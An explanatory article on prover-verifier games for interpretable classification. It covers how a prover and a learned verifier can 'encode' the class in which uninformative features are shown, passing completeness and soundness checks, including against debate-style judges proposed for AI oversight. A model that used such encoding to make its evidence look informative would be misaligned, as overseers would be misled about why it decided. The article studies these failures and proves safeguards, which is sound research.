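# Prover-verifier games: can a learned verifier trust a prover's partial evidence?

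## A prover, a verifier and a part of the input

In a prover-verifier game, one machine-learning program, the prover, sees a whole input and helps a second program, the verifier, answer a question about it. In classification, the prover shows the verifier part of the input, such as a few pixels of a photograph, one entry of a table or some words quoted from a review. The verifier sees only that part and names the class. Researchers hope to get an explanation along with the answer. If a verifier can tell from five words that a review is hostile, those words look like the reason for the verdict, and a person can read them in a second.

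High accuracy does not justify that conclusion. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with photographs of boats and of islands, in which sea and sky occur equally often in both classes. Suppose there are 100 photographs of each class, all showing both sea and sky. The prover shows the verifier a patch of sea from each boat photograph and a patch of sky from each island photograph. A verifier that has learned this pattern classifies all 200 photographs correctly, even though the presence of sea or sky does not distinguish the two classes.

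### Containing a feature and choosing it

The example pulls apart two probabilities that are easy to run together:

- P(boat | the photograph contains sea) = 100/200 = 0.5
- P(boat | the prover chose to show sea) = 100/100 = 1

The verifier's accuracy depends on the probability of the class given the prover's choice of feature, but the claim that a feature explains the class is about the probability of the class given the feature's content. The prover and verifier are *encoding* when the prover conveys the class through which feature it shows rather than through its content. Papers also call this cheating or degeneration.

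The choice of which part of an input to reveal can carry a lot of information. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. When the selector revealed a single pixel, the predictor named the digit with 96.0% accuracy. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and there are only ten digits, so the position of the visible pixel is more than enough to encode the digit. The paper also proves that if the input determines the class, there are at least as many input positions as classes, and training penalizes the selector for each position it reveals, then the best solution reveals at most one position. The penalty is meant to keep explanations short, but it also rewards the selector for encoding the answer in the position it chooses.

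To fix this, they estimate the probability given the content directly. They train a separate evaluator on inputs in which coin flips, made without regard to the input, determine what stays visible. Since the coin flips carry no information about the class, the evaluator can learn only from the visible values. By this test, single pixels could not have identified the digits. The test is reliable only if the evaluator makes sensible predictions from any subset of the input that a prover might pick.

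Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, use conditional dependence to turn the same contrast into a general definition. Roughly, a selection encodes if, given the values the verifier can see, learning that the prover selected those positions still changes the odds of the class. They argue that without encoding, the user gets only the information in the displayed values.

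### Features, precision and information

Wäldchen and colleagues treat an input as a list of numbers, one for each position. A *feature* is a set of positions together with their values, and an input contains the feature if it has those values in those positions. (The boat example is looser than this definition, under which "sea" would be one particular patch in one particular place.) A prover may leave things out, but it may show only features that the input contains. Designers usually also limit a feature's size or shape, for example to at most k pixels or one connected patch. Features can also be higher-level concepts rather than raw pixels or words. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), another program extracts a list of such concepts from the input, and the provers reveal a fixed number of entries from it.

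The *precision* of a feature is the share of inputs containing it that belong to the class for which the prover showed it. Sea has precision 0.5. A feature that occurs in nine boat images and one island image, and that the prover shows for boats, has precision 0.9. If the prover showed it only for the nine boats and showed something else for the island, the verifier would always be right when it saw the feature. The feature's content justifies only 90% certainty, and the rest comes from the prover's choice of when to show it. So encoding comes in degrees, and a partly informative feature can hide some of it.

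*Mutual information* expresses the same thing as a reduction in uncertainty. Write H for entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in bits. For a feature z, the definition is

I = H(class) − H(class | the input contains z).

With balanced classes, the initial uncertainty about the class is 1 bit. A feature with precision 0.9 reduces it to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The feature therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information, and sea carries none.

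Textbook mutual information is a different quantity because it averages over inputs with and without the feature. In a balanced collection of 1,000 images, the same feature, present in only ten of them, would score about 0.005 bits on the textbook measure. The version conditioned on presence works better here because a verifier looking at a feature already knows that the input contains it, so the feature's rarity doesn't matter.

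For a whole strategy, Wäldchen and colleagues average the precision over all the inputs on which the prover acts. The features' average information about the class is at least H(class) minus the entropy of a coin whose bias equals this average precision. With balanced classes, an average precision of 0.9 therefore guarantees at least 0.53 bits. The average also limits how often the prover can show features with low precision. If it is 0.99, the prover shows a feature with precision 0.9 or better for at least nine inputs in ten.

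Precision is the simplest measure, but it can be computed directly only when several images share a feature, as they do for small features in a plain dataset like MNIST. In richer data, a patch of a photograph large enough to indicate the class will hardly ever appear twice in the same dataset, and a share can't be computed from one occurrence. One could instead estimate precision from a model of how the data vary, but any mistakes in the model would carry over to the explanation. Researchers have therefore looked for quantities that anyone can count on a test set.

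### Completeness, soundness and the adversary

The two quantities come from a three-player game. Wäldchen and colleagues call the verifier Arthur and the cooperative prover Merlin. They add an adversarial prover, Morgana, which tries to make Arthur choose a wrong class by showing him real parts of the same input. Arthur may abstain by answering "Don't know!".

*Completeness* is the share of inputs on which the cooperative prover gets the verifier to name the correct class. *Soundness* is the share on which the adversarial prover fails to make the verifier name a wrong class, so the verifier succeeds if it either answers correctly or abstains. In the formal version, each figure is measured on the class where the verifier does worse, ε_c is 1 minus completeness, and ε_s is 1 minus soundness. A high score on either measure alone is easy to achieve. For example, a verifier that always abstains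 has perfect soundness but zero completeness.

Put the adversary into the boat and island game. At the outset the verifier answers "boat" to sea and "island" to sky. The adversarial prover takes a photograph of a boat, shows its sky, and gets the answer "island". As every photograph contains both patches, the trick never fails. Further training therefore pushes the verifier to abstain on sea and sky alike. But the verifier has no indication of who sent a patch, so it must now abstain on the cooperative prover's sea and sky too, and the old code is worthless. To be of any use, the cooperative prover has to move to features that the adversary cannot find in the other class, say a hull for boats and a palm tree for islands. If every photograph contains the feature proper to its class and none contains the other, the three stages look like this:

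| Verifier's rule | Cooperative prover shows | Completeness | Soundness | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea means boat, sky means island | Sea or sky | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Abstain on sea and sky | Sea or sky | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hull means boat, palm means island, otherwise abstain | Hull or palm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pair gains nothing if the verifier abstains only on sky and still answers "boat" to sea. With the cooperative prover's help, it gets every boat right but no islands, and the adversary can make it call every island a boat. Averaged over both classes, completeness and soundness would each be 0.5. Scoring uses the worse class because there both are zero.

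The adversary is useful because provers can show only what is in the input. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this for text, in a simplified model where words occur independently of one another within each class and the provers pick each word independently. Suppose a word occurs in 60% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. The cooperative prover can show it as evidence of a positive review up to 60% of the time, but an adversary imitating that evidence on negative reviews can show it at most 10% of the time. If every review contains a comma, the adversary can show it as often as the cooperative prover does. In this model, the adversary's best strategy is to copy the cooperative prover's rate for each word as far as the text allows. The cooperative prover's best reply is to choose words whose frequencies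 differ most between the classes.

The players' incentives favour this outcome, but training may not reach it, and real data are less clear-cut than the example of hulls and palm trees. When features have to be small, there may be no strategy that achieves both perfect completeness and perfect soundness, as Wäldchen and colleagues report for the tasks in their experiments. Measured soundness also depends on the adversary, since almost any verifier will look sound against a weak one. A guarantee about precision therefore requires two quantities in addition to the completeness and soundness scores. Asymmetric feature correlation measures how unevenly features bunch together in the two classes, and the relative success rate compares the adversary's strength with the cooperative prover's.

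### Two origins

The vocabulary comes from complexity theory. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989; first version 1985) studied a prover with unlimited computing power that tries to convince a verifier that a mathematical statement is true. The verifier can flip coins but has only polynomial time (time bounded by a power of the input's length). It must accept true statements with overwhelming probability, and no prover can make it accept a false one with more than negligible probability. Completeness and soundness derive from these two conditions.

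In *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, Babai (1985) independently developed a similar system, in which the prover sees the verifier's coin flips. Babai and Moran (1988) later explained it with a story in which King Arthur recognises Merlin's supernatural abilities but does not trust him. In the Merlin-Arthur variant, Merlin first sends a single certificate, which Arthur then checks using random coins. A classifier that receives one feature and gives one answer has the same structure.

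The classification game resembles an interactive proof less closely than the shared terms suggest. In an interactive proof, both players have the whole input, but the verifier has limited computing time. In the classification game, the verifier sees only the part of the input that the prover shows it. Classical soundness holds against every possible prover, whereas experimenters measure a trained verifier's soundness against whichever adversary is available. A classical verifier can also reduce its error by repeating the protocol with new random bits, but a trained classifier gives the same answer each time it is shown the same feature.

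The practice of selecting evidence also arose separately in research on language. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) wanted a model to justify its predictions with short extracts, which they called rationales. They trained a generator, which picks words from a text, together with an encoder, which makes the prediction from those words alone. The training loss added the prediction error to a penalty for each selected word and a penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words. The system was given no labels showing which words were good evidence. In their example from a beer review, a model that predicts five stars for color should also point to the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In tests on beer reviews, about 96% of the words the system picked for appearance came from sentences that human annotators had marked as being about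 appearance.

That result shows that a purely cooperative pair can find sensible evidence. But as long as the encoder predicts well, no term in the loss distinguishes a telling phrase from a private code. The selected words can also come from the right sentence without settling the rating. Three years later, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) used the term "degeneration" for the use of trivial signals such as punctuation or position. In one of its examples, the 2016 method had extracted little more than "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two instances of "no" from a beer review.

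Researchers combined the two lines of work by adding an adversary to the rationale game and scoring it in proof-theoretic terms. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) supplied the general name "prover-verifier game". Its game is related to the one described here but broader. A single prover argues for a given answer whether or not it is true, and the verifier sees both the input and the prover's message. The paper uses "precision" for the share of the verifier's "yes" answers that are correct, so the term describes the verifier rather than a feature.

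Four designs recur in this literature. Lei and colleagues' pair has no adversary. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a complement adversary, a classifier that tries to predict the class from whatever the prover left out. Chang and colleagues, and later Wäldchen and colleagues, use an adversarial prover, and their verifier judges each feature alone without knowing which prover sent it. In the fourth design, debate, the verifier sees the features from both provers together before it answers. Wäldchen and colleagues take this format from a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei.

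## Constructed examples in which uninformative features reveal the class

For each of the four designs, there is a dataset small enough to check by hand on which the prover and verifier score well using features that carry little or no information about the class. These examples are useful for testing theorems, because any proof that a design yields informative features needs an assumption about the data or the players that rules out the example for that design. They are not evidence of how often trained systems behave this way.

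### No adversary: first word, last word

In one constructed example, a set of ten-word beer reviews is half positive and half negative, and every review begins with "This" and ends with "beer". The prover shows the verifier the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. A verifier that answers "negative" to "This" and "positive" to "beer" is always right. Yet both words occur in every review, so the presence of either one has precision 0.5 and gives zero bits of information about the class.

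*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives the general form of this example, which requires only that the prover can work out the class from the full text. A limit on length doesn't help, since the rationale is already just one word. If the verifier can see which positions are visible, the reviews can begin and end with any words. A less obvious code assigns different words to each class. Most reviews of a beer's appearance mention a color, so the players can agree that some colors stand for "positive" and others for "negative". The paper suggests that a trained pair may have done this.

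How much a prover can signal through its selection is a matter of counting. If the input has D positions, the number of different selections with at most n visible positions is

C(D,0) + C(D,1) + … + C(D,n),

where C(D,i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of D. The prover needs a separate selection for each of the K classes. For n = 1 the sum is D + 1, so one visible position is enough whenever K is no larger than D. This count is the core of the lemma by which Jethani and colleagues showed that the best solution reveals at most one position. Showing nothing is also a selection, so the cheapest perfect code shows nothing for the most common class and one position for each of the others.

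They extend the argument to inputs that leave the class uncertain. The verifier should then output a probability, and the prover needs one selection for each probability it might convey. A 100-word review has 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 selections of at most two words. These are enough to convey, in steps of 0.02 percentage points, the probability that the review is positive, even if the verifier reads none of the words.

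Encoding can also hide a relevant feature behind other relevant features. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain whose level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, determines which test best predicts their risk of death. If the level is abnormal, doctors should look at heart imaging, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A prover that shows only the appropriate image conveys the troponin result without showing it, so a doctor reading the explanation would see a sensible image but not learn that troponin had played a part. When training penalizes each revealed feature and every branch of such a decision tree ends in a different set of features, the best solution leaves out features that serve only to choose the branch.

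One way to exclude all these codes is to change how the verifier learns. Jethani and colleagues' explanation method, REAL-X, trains the verifier on randomly selected parts of inputs, just as they train their evaluator, and trains the prover to find parts on which that verifier does well. The verifier cannot learn the code from this training. Half of the training reviews in which coin flips leave only "This" visible are positive, so its best answer is 50%. Training a new verifier on the prover's selections would not exclude the codes, because it could learn them just as the old one did.

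Random selection would also defeat the other three examples, because their signals have precision at or near 0.5. The drawback is the number of subsets the verifier must learn. A ten-word review has 1,024 subsets, but an MNIST image has about 10²³⁶, and the verifier can train on only a tiny fraction of them. The other designs let the verifier learn from the prover's selections and rely on an adversary to prevent the two from using uninformative features to signal the class.

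### A complement adversary: four film reviews

The complement adversary in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* sees only the words the prover does not show, so if the prover shows only a code word, the adversary still gets the real evidence. In the beer example, it would get nine words containing the whole opinion and would classify every review correctly.

Write R for the words the prover shows and Rᶜ for the rest. The verifier's loss L_p measures the error of its predictions from R, and the adversary's loss L_c measures the error of its predictions from Rᶜ. Both are cross-entropies, and each classifier tries to minimize its own. Given enough capacity, they bring these losses down to H(class | R) and H(class | Rᶜ), the uncertainty that remains after seeing one part or the other. The prover minimizes

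L_p + λ · max(L_p − L_c + h, 0) + penalties for length and fragmentation.

The weight λ scales the middle term, and the margin h sets how far the adversary's loss L_c must exceed the verifier's loss L_p for that term to reach zero. Beyond that point, the prover gains nothing by hiding more. With the first-word, last-word code, both losses are zero, so the prover incurs a penalty of λh. It can reduce this penalty by moving informative words into the rationale, where the adversary can't see them. With two balanced classes, h can be at most 1 bit, which requires the verifier to be certain and the adversary to be guessing. In training, the prover's reward uses the two classifiers' accuracies instead of their losses, which keeps the reward bounded.

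The paper's theorem concerns selection rules that meet three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** R predicts the class as well as the full text does.
- **Comprehensiveness:** H(class | Rᶜ) is at least H(class | R) + h.
- **Compactness:** R stays within set limits on the number of words and the number of breaks between them.

Any rule that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact is a global optimum of the prover's objective. L_p can't fall below the uncertainty that remains given the full text, and it reaches that floor exactly when the rule is sufficient. The middle term and the penalties can't fall below zero, and they reach zero when the rule is comprehensive and compact. If such a rule exists, every global optimum must therefore meet all three conditions. But such a rule may not exist. If a reviewer repeats the verdict in more words than the prover may show, some of the evidence always remains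 in the text that isn't shown, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

A more serious limitation is that both entropies describe the class given what this particular prover chose to show or leave out. Encoding inflates exactly that kind of certainty. Wäldchen and colleagues exploit the gap with four short reviews:

| Review | Class | Shown | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie is good | Positive | good | The movie is |
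| The movie is not bad | Positive | The, bad | movie is not |
| The movie is bad | Negative | bad | The movie is |
| The movie is not good | Negative | The, good | movie is not |

The prover always shows the adjective, and it adds "The" if the review contains "not". The verifier has learned to treat "The" as a negation. The four sets of shown words are all different, so the verifier can identify the class every time. The adversary receives "The movie is" from one positive and one negative review, and likewise "movie is not", so it can do no better than chance.

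The shown words are nevertheless uninformative. "Good" occurs in one positive and one negative review, and so does "bad". Adding "The" makes no difference, because every review contains it. Each shown set therefore has precision 0.5. In the theorem's terms, H(class | R) is 0 and H(class | Rᶜ) is 1 bit, so the code is comprehensive even at the largest possible margin. If the limits allow two words in two separate pieces, the code is also compact and therefore a global optimum.

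The example works only if a word counts as the same feature regardless of its position. If position mattered, "good" as the fourth word would occur only in the first review and would be perfectly informative. The example is also somewhat unfair, because "The movie is not good" contains every word of "The movie is good". No selection from the shorter review could therefore have precision above 0.5.

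Both problems disappear if "really" is added wherever "not" is missing, as in "The movie is really good", so that the adjective is always the fifth word. The prover can now give real evidence by showing the last two words, such as "really good" or "not bad", since each pair occurs in only one review. But the code still works, and the prover has no reason to give it up because both strategies meet all three conditions. Over the four reviews, the code shows six words and the real evidence shows eight, so a penalty on every word shown would favor the code.

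The trick depends on a word that reverses the meaning of another. In the original four reviews, the class is positive if exactly one of "good" and "not" is present, a relationship called XOR. Chang and colleagues' model would exclude this because it assumes that words occur independently within each class, whereas here "good" and "not" each occur in half of the positive reviews but never together. Requiring the shown words to form a single unbroken phrase would also block this particular code, but the experiments on beer-appearance reviews in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* allowed four pieces on average. Wäldchen and colleagues don't claim that real systems are likely to find such codes. They also think a careful reformulation of the objective might deal with them, because the shown words overlap with informative sets of words.

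An adversarial prover would break this code. Given "The movie is bad", it shows "The" and "bad", and the verifier answers "positive". It can mislead the verifier on the other three reviews in the same way, by reversing the cooperative prover's choice of whether to show "The".

Even without encoding, a complement adversary favors showing all the evidence, while an adversarial prover favors a short proof. Suppose a review calls a beer "awful", "undrinkable" and "a disgrace". Against a complement adversary, the prover has to show all three expressions, because any one left out would reveal the class. Against an adversarial prover, "awful" is enough, provided the word hardly ever occurs in positive reviews. Wäldchen and colleagues describe this as the difference between all the features that are sufficient to decide the class and only those that are necessary. "Necessary" is slightly confusing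 here, because any of the three expressions would be enough on its own.

Whether an inventory is better depends on the reader's purpose. Someone checking whether a decision could have been based on a protected attribute would want one, though a tight length limit may make one impossible. An inventory handles mixed reviews less well, because it puts a reviewer's praise for the color and complaint about the smell into one selection. Chang and colleagues designed their game partly to avoid this, with provers that look for evidence for each class separately.

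### An adversarial prover: fish and fruit

An adversarial prover can only use what the input contains, and some datasets give it very little to work with. Wäldchen and colleagues construct one from six different fish and six different fruits, arranged in fourteen images:

- **Class A:** six images with one fish each, and one image with all six fruits.
- **Class B:** six images with one fruit each, and one image with all six fish.

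The prover may show the verifier one item from the image. When the image contains a suitable item, the prover shows a fish if the class is A and a fruit if the class is B. The verifier answers "A" when shown a fish and "B" when shown a fruit.

In class A, the cooperative prover succeeds on the six single-fish images and fails on the remaining image, which has no fish. Completeness is therefore 6/7, and ε_c = 1/7. The adversary needs a fruit to make the verifier answer "B" on an image from class A, and only the six-fruit image contains any. The adversary therefore succeeds on one image in seven, and ε_s = 1/7. Class B gives the same figures with fish and fruit exchanged.

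Each fish occurs in exactly two images, alone in class A and with the other five in class B, so its precision is 1/2. The same is true of every fruit. The average precision is 1/2 whatever the prover shows from the two crowded images, and the features carry zero bits about the class.

With n fish and n fruits, ε_c and ε_s are both 1/(n + 1), so they shrink as the dataset grows, while precision stays at 1/2. With 99 of each, the prover and verifier would achieve 99% completeness and 99% soundness using features that carry no information.

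The adversary fools the verifier on every image where that is possible, but those opportunities are concentrated in a few images. Six fish that are spread over six images in class A share a single image in class B. Asymmetric feature correlation measures this concentration, and for this dataset κ = 6. Without the two crowded images, each fish would be perfect evidence for class A, which is why the code looks so much like honest evidence on a test set.

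Chang and colleagues concluded that their game would not suffer from encoding, because the adversary can match any uninformative word. The fish example shows how much that argument depends on independence. Each fish occurs in 1/7 of the images in either class. Under independence, the adversary could show each of the six fish 1/7 of the time in class B and match the cooperative prover's rates exactly. In the actual dataset, it can show a fish in only one of the seven class B images, because all six fish are in the same image and it chooses only once per image. The cooperative prover shows a fish in six of the seven class A images.

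Assuming that items occur independently would exclude this dataset. Every item has the same frequency in both classes, so if items were also independent, the two classes would be statistically identical and no strategy could tell them apart. But words and pixels are rarely independent in real data. Wäldchen and colleagues drop the independence assumption and include κ in their lower bound on precision instead, so the guarantee weakens as the bunching increases.

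Larger features would also help here. Suppose each item has its own fixed place in the image and the prover may show two places. A fish and an empty fish place occur together only in class A, and two fish occur together only in class B. With the corresponding rules for fruit, the prover and verifier could reach a precision of 1. They would have a reason to switch to these features, since completeness and soundness would both rise from 6/7 to 1.

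But that incentive can be tiny. Wäldchen and colleagues also describe images in which the bunched features are combinations of pixels, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with image size. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten pixels from an image of 20. One class could contain an image for each choice, with those ten pixels red and the rest gray, while the other class contains a single all-red image. Any set of ten red pixels then occurs once in each class. If the classes also mirror each other in blue, as with the fruit, a pair that uses red for one class and blue for the other fails on only one image in 184,757. There is a better strategy here too, because a gray pixel among red ones rules out the all-red image. But switching to it would improve the scores so little that training might never lead to it.

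A complement adversary does no better on the fish and fruit. The prover keeps its original strategy and can show any one item from a crowded image. The other twelve images each contain only one item, so removing it leaves nothing. The adversary has to guess on these and gets half of them right. It classifies both crowded images correctly from the five items that remain in each. Its accuracy is therefore 8/14, or 57%, while the verifier's is 12/14, or 86%. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, the adversary would be right 50.5% of the time and the verifier 99%.

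The strategy is still encoding by the definition of Puli and colleagues. A visible fish alone leaves the odds even, but the prover's choice to show it makes class A much more likely. Because the definition takes that choice into account, it covers what both adversaries miss, though applying it requires an estimate of how likely each class is given the visible values alone.

### Debate: a chain of numbers

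In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two debaters state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a judge decides who gave the most useful true information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the image version, the debaters reveal pixels, which they can select misleadingly but can't falsify. Wäldchen and colleagues consider a simpler form in which each prover sends one feature and the verifier looks at both before answering.

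Their counterexample is a chain of points, each made of an odd number followed by an even number, with a difference of one between them. A chain of eight points looks like this:

| Class −1 | Class +1 |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| (3, 4) | (5, 4) |
| (5, 6) | (7, 6) |
| (7, 8) | (9, 8) |

In class −1 the odd number in each pair is smaller than the even one, and in class +1 it is larger. Each prover may show one number from the point. Every number from 2 to 8 occurs once in each class. For example, 3 occurs in (3, 4) in class −1 and in (3, 2) in class +1. But 1 occurs only in (1, 2) and 9 only in (9, 8), so either of these numbers is fully informative.

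The cooperative prover always shows the smaller number. The verifier takes the smallest number it receives, assumes the other is one higher, and names the class of that pair. On (3, 4), the cooperative prover shows 3, and the adversary can show 4, repeat 3, or show nothing. If the adversary shows 4, the verifier has the whole point. Otherwise, the verifier assumes the point is (3, 4) rather than (3, 2), which is also correct. The verifier therefore classifies all eight points correctly whatever the adversary does.

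Over the eight points, the cooperative prover shows each number from 1 to 8 once. Seven of these numbers have precision 0.5 and one has precision 1, so the average is 0.5625. For a chain of 2n points the average is 1/2 + 1/(4n), which approaches 1/2 as the chain gets longer. The informative ends aren't essential. Replacing (9, 8) with (1, 8) joins them to form a ring in which every number from 1 to 8 occurs once in each class. The prover then shows whichever of a point's two numbers comes first going round the ring, and the code works as before.

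A verifier that judged each number separately couldn't use this code. It would have to treat every number as the smaller of its pair, so it would take 4 to mean (5, 4). The adversary could then fool it on every point of the eight-point chain except (9, 8). On (3, 4), for example, the adversary would show 4. According to Wäldchen and colleagues, the best strategy for judging features one at a time reaches completeness and soundness of only 2/3 on this kind of data. Seeing both features raises the scores to 1, but the numbers the cooperative prover shows are no more informative than before.

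This example is a milder objection to debate than the fish and fruit example is to using an adversarial prover. If the adversary reveals the other number, the two numbers together determine the class. Irving and colleagues wanted debate to produce correct verdicts, which it does here, and they didn't require each piece of evidence to be informative by itself. If the adversary stays silent or repeats the same number, the verdict is still correct, but it depends on a convention between prover and verifier, and a person who saw only the number 3 would have no grounds for choosing a class.

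The training procedure in the original debate experiment would have excluded this code. Irving and colleagues trained their judge in advance on randomly chosen nonzero pixels and kept it fixed while the debaters played. A judge trained on random numbers from the chain would give even odds on seeing 3, and the adversary could keep it at even odds by repeating the number. Irving and colleagues warned against training the judge together with the debaters, but for a different reason. Joint training requires someone to know the correct answer during the game, and debate is meant for questions where nobody does. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that if the judge does learn alongside the debaters, a guarantee like theirs would need a restriction on the judge's strategies or on the structure of the data.

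## A proved lower bound on how informative the shown features are

The fish and fruit dataset shows that high completeness and soundness don't guarantee informative features unless the data meet some further condition. Chang and colleagues require words to be independent, while Wäldchen and colleagues' main result depends on asymmetric feature correlation.

### An earlier theorem for independent words

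Chang and colleagues analyze the evidence for one class at a time. The first half of their theorem gives a formula for the adversary's copying strategy. Suppose the cooperative prover shows a word in a share p of the positive reviews, and a share Q of the negative reviews contain that word. Against the best possible verifier, the adversary should show it in a share q of the negative reviews, where

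q = min(p, Q)

The second half concerns the cooperative prover, which has a limit on the average number of words it shows. Its best strategy is to choose a fixed set of words, show them whenever they occur and never show any others, except that it may show one word only some of the times it occurs. Every word in the set is more common in positive reviews than in negative ones. Among such sets, the prover picks the one with the highest "class-wise mutual information", which is the positive reviews' contribution to the standard mutual information between the class and the words in the set. The theorem also allows other functions in place of the logarithm in that formula.

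Real reviews and trained networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that if words were independent, one could model the distribution directly, without a game. They also object that the theorem's provers choose one feature at a time, without context. Such a prover can show several words, but it can't choose "not" because "bad" comes next. The theorem doesn't describe the system that Chang and colleagues tested, because the provers they trained read the whole text.

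The theorem also covers only players that use their best strategies. A trained verifier might name the right class from 95% of the cooperative prover's selections and be fooled by 1% of the adversary's. The theorem provides no way to convert those rates into an amount of information.

### Removing the inputs on which the verifier fails

Wäldchen and colleagues' first theorem doesn't need independence, and the provers may look at the whole input before choosing. Fix the cooperative prover's strategy and call it M. An input counts as a failure if the verifier doesn't name its class on seeing M's feature, or names the wrong class on seeing the adversary's. Let ε_M be the share of failures when the adversary plays perfectly and the verifier uses whichever rule keeps that share lowest:

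ε_M = min over verifiers of (max over adversaries of P(failure)).

The theorem is that there is a set D′, containing at least a fraction 1 − ε_M of the data, within which every feature M shows has precision 1.

For the proof, let D′ be the set of inputs on which the best verifier doesn't fail. Suppose D′ includes a boat photograph from which M shows a certain patch, and also an island photograph that contains the same patch. The verifier doesn't fail on the boat photograph, so it answers "boat" when shown the patch. But then the adversary could show the patch from the island photograph, and the verifier would answer "boat" there too. It would therefore fail on the island photograph, which contradicts that photograph's being in D′. So within D′, each feature that M shows occurs in only one class.

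The argument works for any verifier, though a worse one fails on more inputs and so makes D′ smaller. But the adversary has to be perfect. A weaker one might miss the patch in the island photograph, and the photograph would then stay in D′ and lower the precision.

The theorem can't be extended from D′ to all the data. In the fish and fruit dataset, the verifier fails on the two crowded images out of 14, so ε_M is 1/7 and D′ consists of the 12 images with a single item. Within D′, a fish always means class A and precision is 1. Restoring the two crowded images lowers precision to 1/2. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, the crowded images are only 1% of the data, but restoring them still lowers precision to 1/2. A simple bound such as "average precision is at least 1 − ε_M" is therefore false. A feature's precision depends only on the images that contain it, and one crowded image can contain dozens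 of features.

This limits the theorem's practical value. A person who sees a fish wants to know how often images with that fish belong to class A. To use the guarantee for D′, they would first have to know that the image isn't one of the exceptions.

### Asymmetric feature correlation

To get a bound for all the data, Wäldchen and colleagues measure how differently features bunch together in the two classes. Choose a class l and a set of features F, and let F* be all the inputs that contain at least one feature from F. For each feature z in F, compare how common it is among the F* inputs of the two classes:

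κ_l(z, F) = P(input contains z | input in F*, other class) / P(input contains z | input in F*, class l).

Each feature in F appears in a larger share of the F* inputs when the features tend to occur together than when they are spread across different inputs. The ratio is high if the features tend to occur together in the other class but are spread out in class l.

Asymmetric feature correlation, or AFC, combines these ratios into a single number κ. For each class-l input in F*, take the highest ratio among the features from F that it contains, and average the results over those inputs. Then κ is the highest average that any choice of l and F can produce:

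κ = max over l and F of E[max κ_l(z, F)],

where the expectation runs over class-l inputs in F*, and the inner maximum over the features of F in that input.

*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) gives a version that requires only counting. Suppose l is class A in the fish and fruit dataset and F is the set of six fish. In class B, only one image contains fish, and it contains all six, so the numerator is 1/1. In class A, six images contain a fish, and each fish is in only one of them, so the denominator is 1/6. The ratio is 6 for every fish, so the average is also 6. Wäldchen's own example has the same arrangement with four letters and four digits. There κ is 4, and completeness and soundness are both 4/5.

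κ and precision are different measures, so a high κ doesn't necessarily mean low precision. Suppose "awful" occurs in 60 of 100 negative reviews and one of 100 positive ones. If F contains only that word, then every input in F* contains it, and the ratio is 1/1 even though the word is highly informative. The ratio is also 1 for a comma, or any other single feature that occurs in both classes, so κ is at least 1 in any dataset with such a feature. It rises above 1 only when the features in some set occur together more in one class than in the other.

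Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed K, the largest number of features that any one input contains. The proof assigns to each class-l input in F* the feature it contains with the highest ratio. The share of inputs assigned to z is at most the share that contain z, which is the denominator of z's ratio. Averaging multiplies each ratio by the share of inputs assigned to its feature, so the average is at most the sum of the numerators. That sum is the average number of features from F in an F* input of the other class, which is at most K. In the fish and fruit example, K is 6 if the prover may show one item, so no other choice of F could give a higher value than the fish do.

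For realistic features, this limit is rarely low enough to be useful. A 5 × 5 patch can be placed at 576 positions in a 28 × 28 image. If the prover may show any set of pixels, K is 2^d for an image with d pixels. κ itself can also grow exponentially, not just the limit on it. In the dataset of red pixels, where the prover shows ten pixels out of 20, κ is 184,756.

*Neural Concept Verifier* suggests a much lower limit, κ ≤ m, for provers that show at most m concepts. This limit would hold if each concept were a separate feature, but the verifier receives all m concepts together, so each combination of m concepts is a separate feature. κ can therefore be much larger than m, as in the red-pixel example, where m is only ten. A low κ remains an assumption for this design too.

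### The relative success rate

A perfect adversary has to try every feature, which is possible for small tables. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of census records with 14 columns. There are 3,432 ways to show seven of them, so a computer can check every choice for every person. Photographs have too many possible features to try, so the adversary is an optimizer or a neural network that may miss features that would fool the verifier.

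The *relative success rate* α corrects for this. Let F_l now be the features that the cooperative prover shows for class-l inputs and that convince the verifier, and let F_l* be all inputs that contain at least one of them. Then

α = min over l of P(adversary gets the answer l | input in F_l*, other class) / P(cooperative prover gets the answer l | input in F_l*, class l).

Suppose 20 island photographs contain a patch that the cooperative prover uses as evidence of boats. The adversary gets the answer "boat" on five of them, while the cooperative prover succeeds on every boat photograph that contains such a patch. If the ratio for the other class is no lower, α is 0.25. The adversary found only a quarter of the failures that a perfect one would have found among these photographs, so the measured ε_s is too low, and dividing it by α corrects for this. For a perfect adversary, α is at least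 1 and no correction is needed.

This is much less demanding than requiring a perfect adversary. The adversary doesn't have to find features that the cooperative prover never uses, and it may miss some that the prover does use, as long as its success rate is comparable. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be reasonably high if the adversary's algorithm is at least as powerful as the cooperative prover's. An adversary that uses an optimizer, for example, can run it for more steps or from more starting points.

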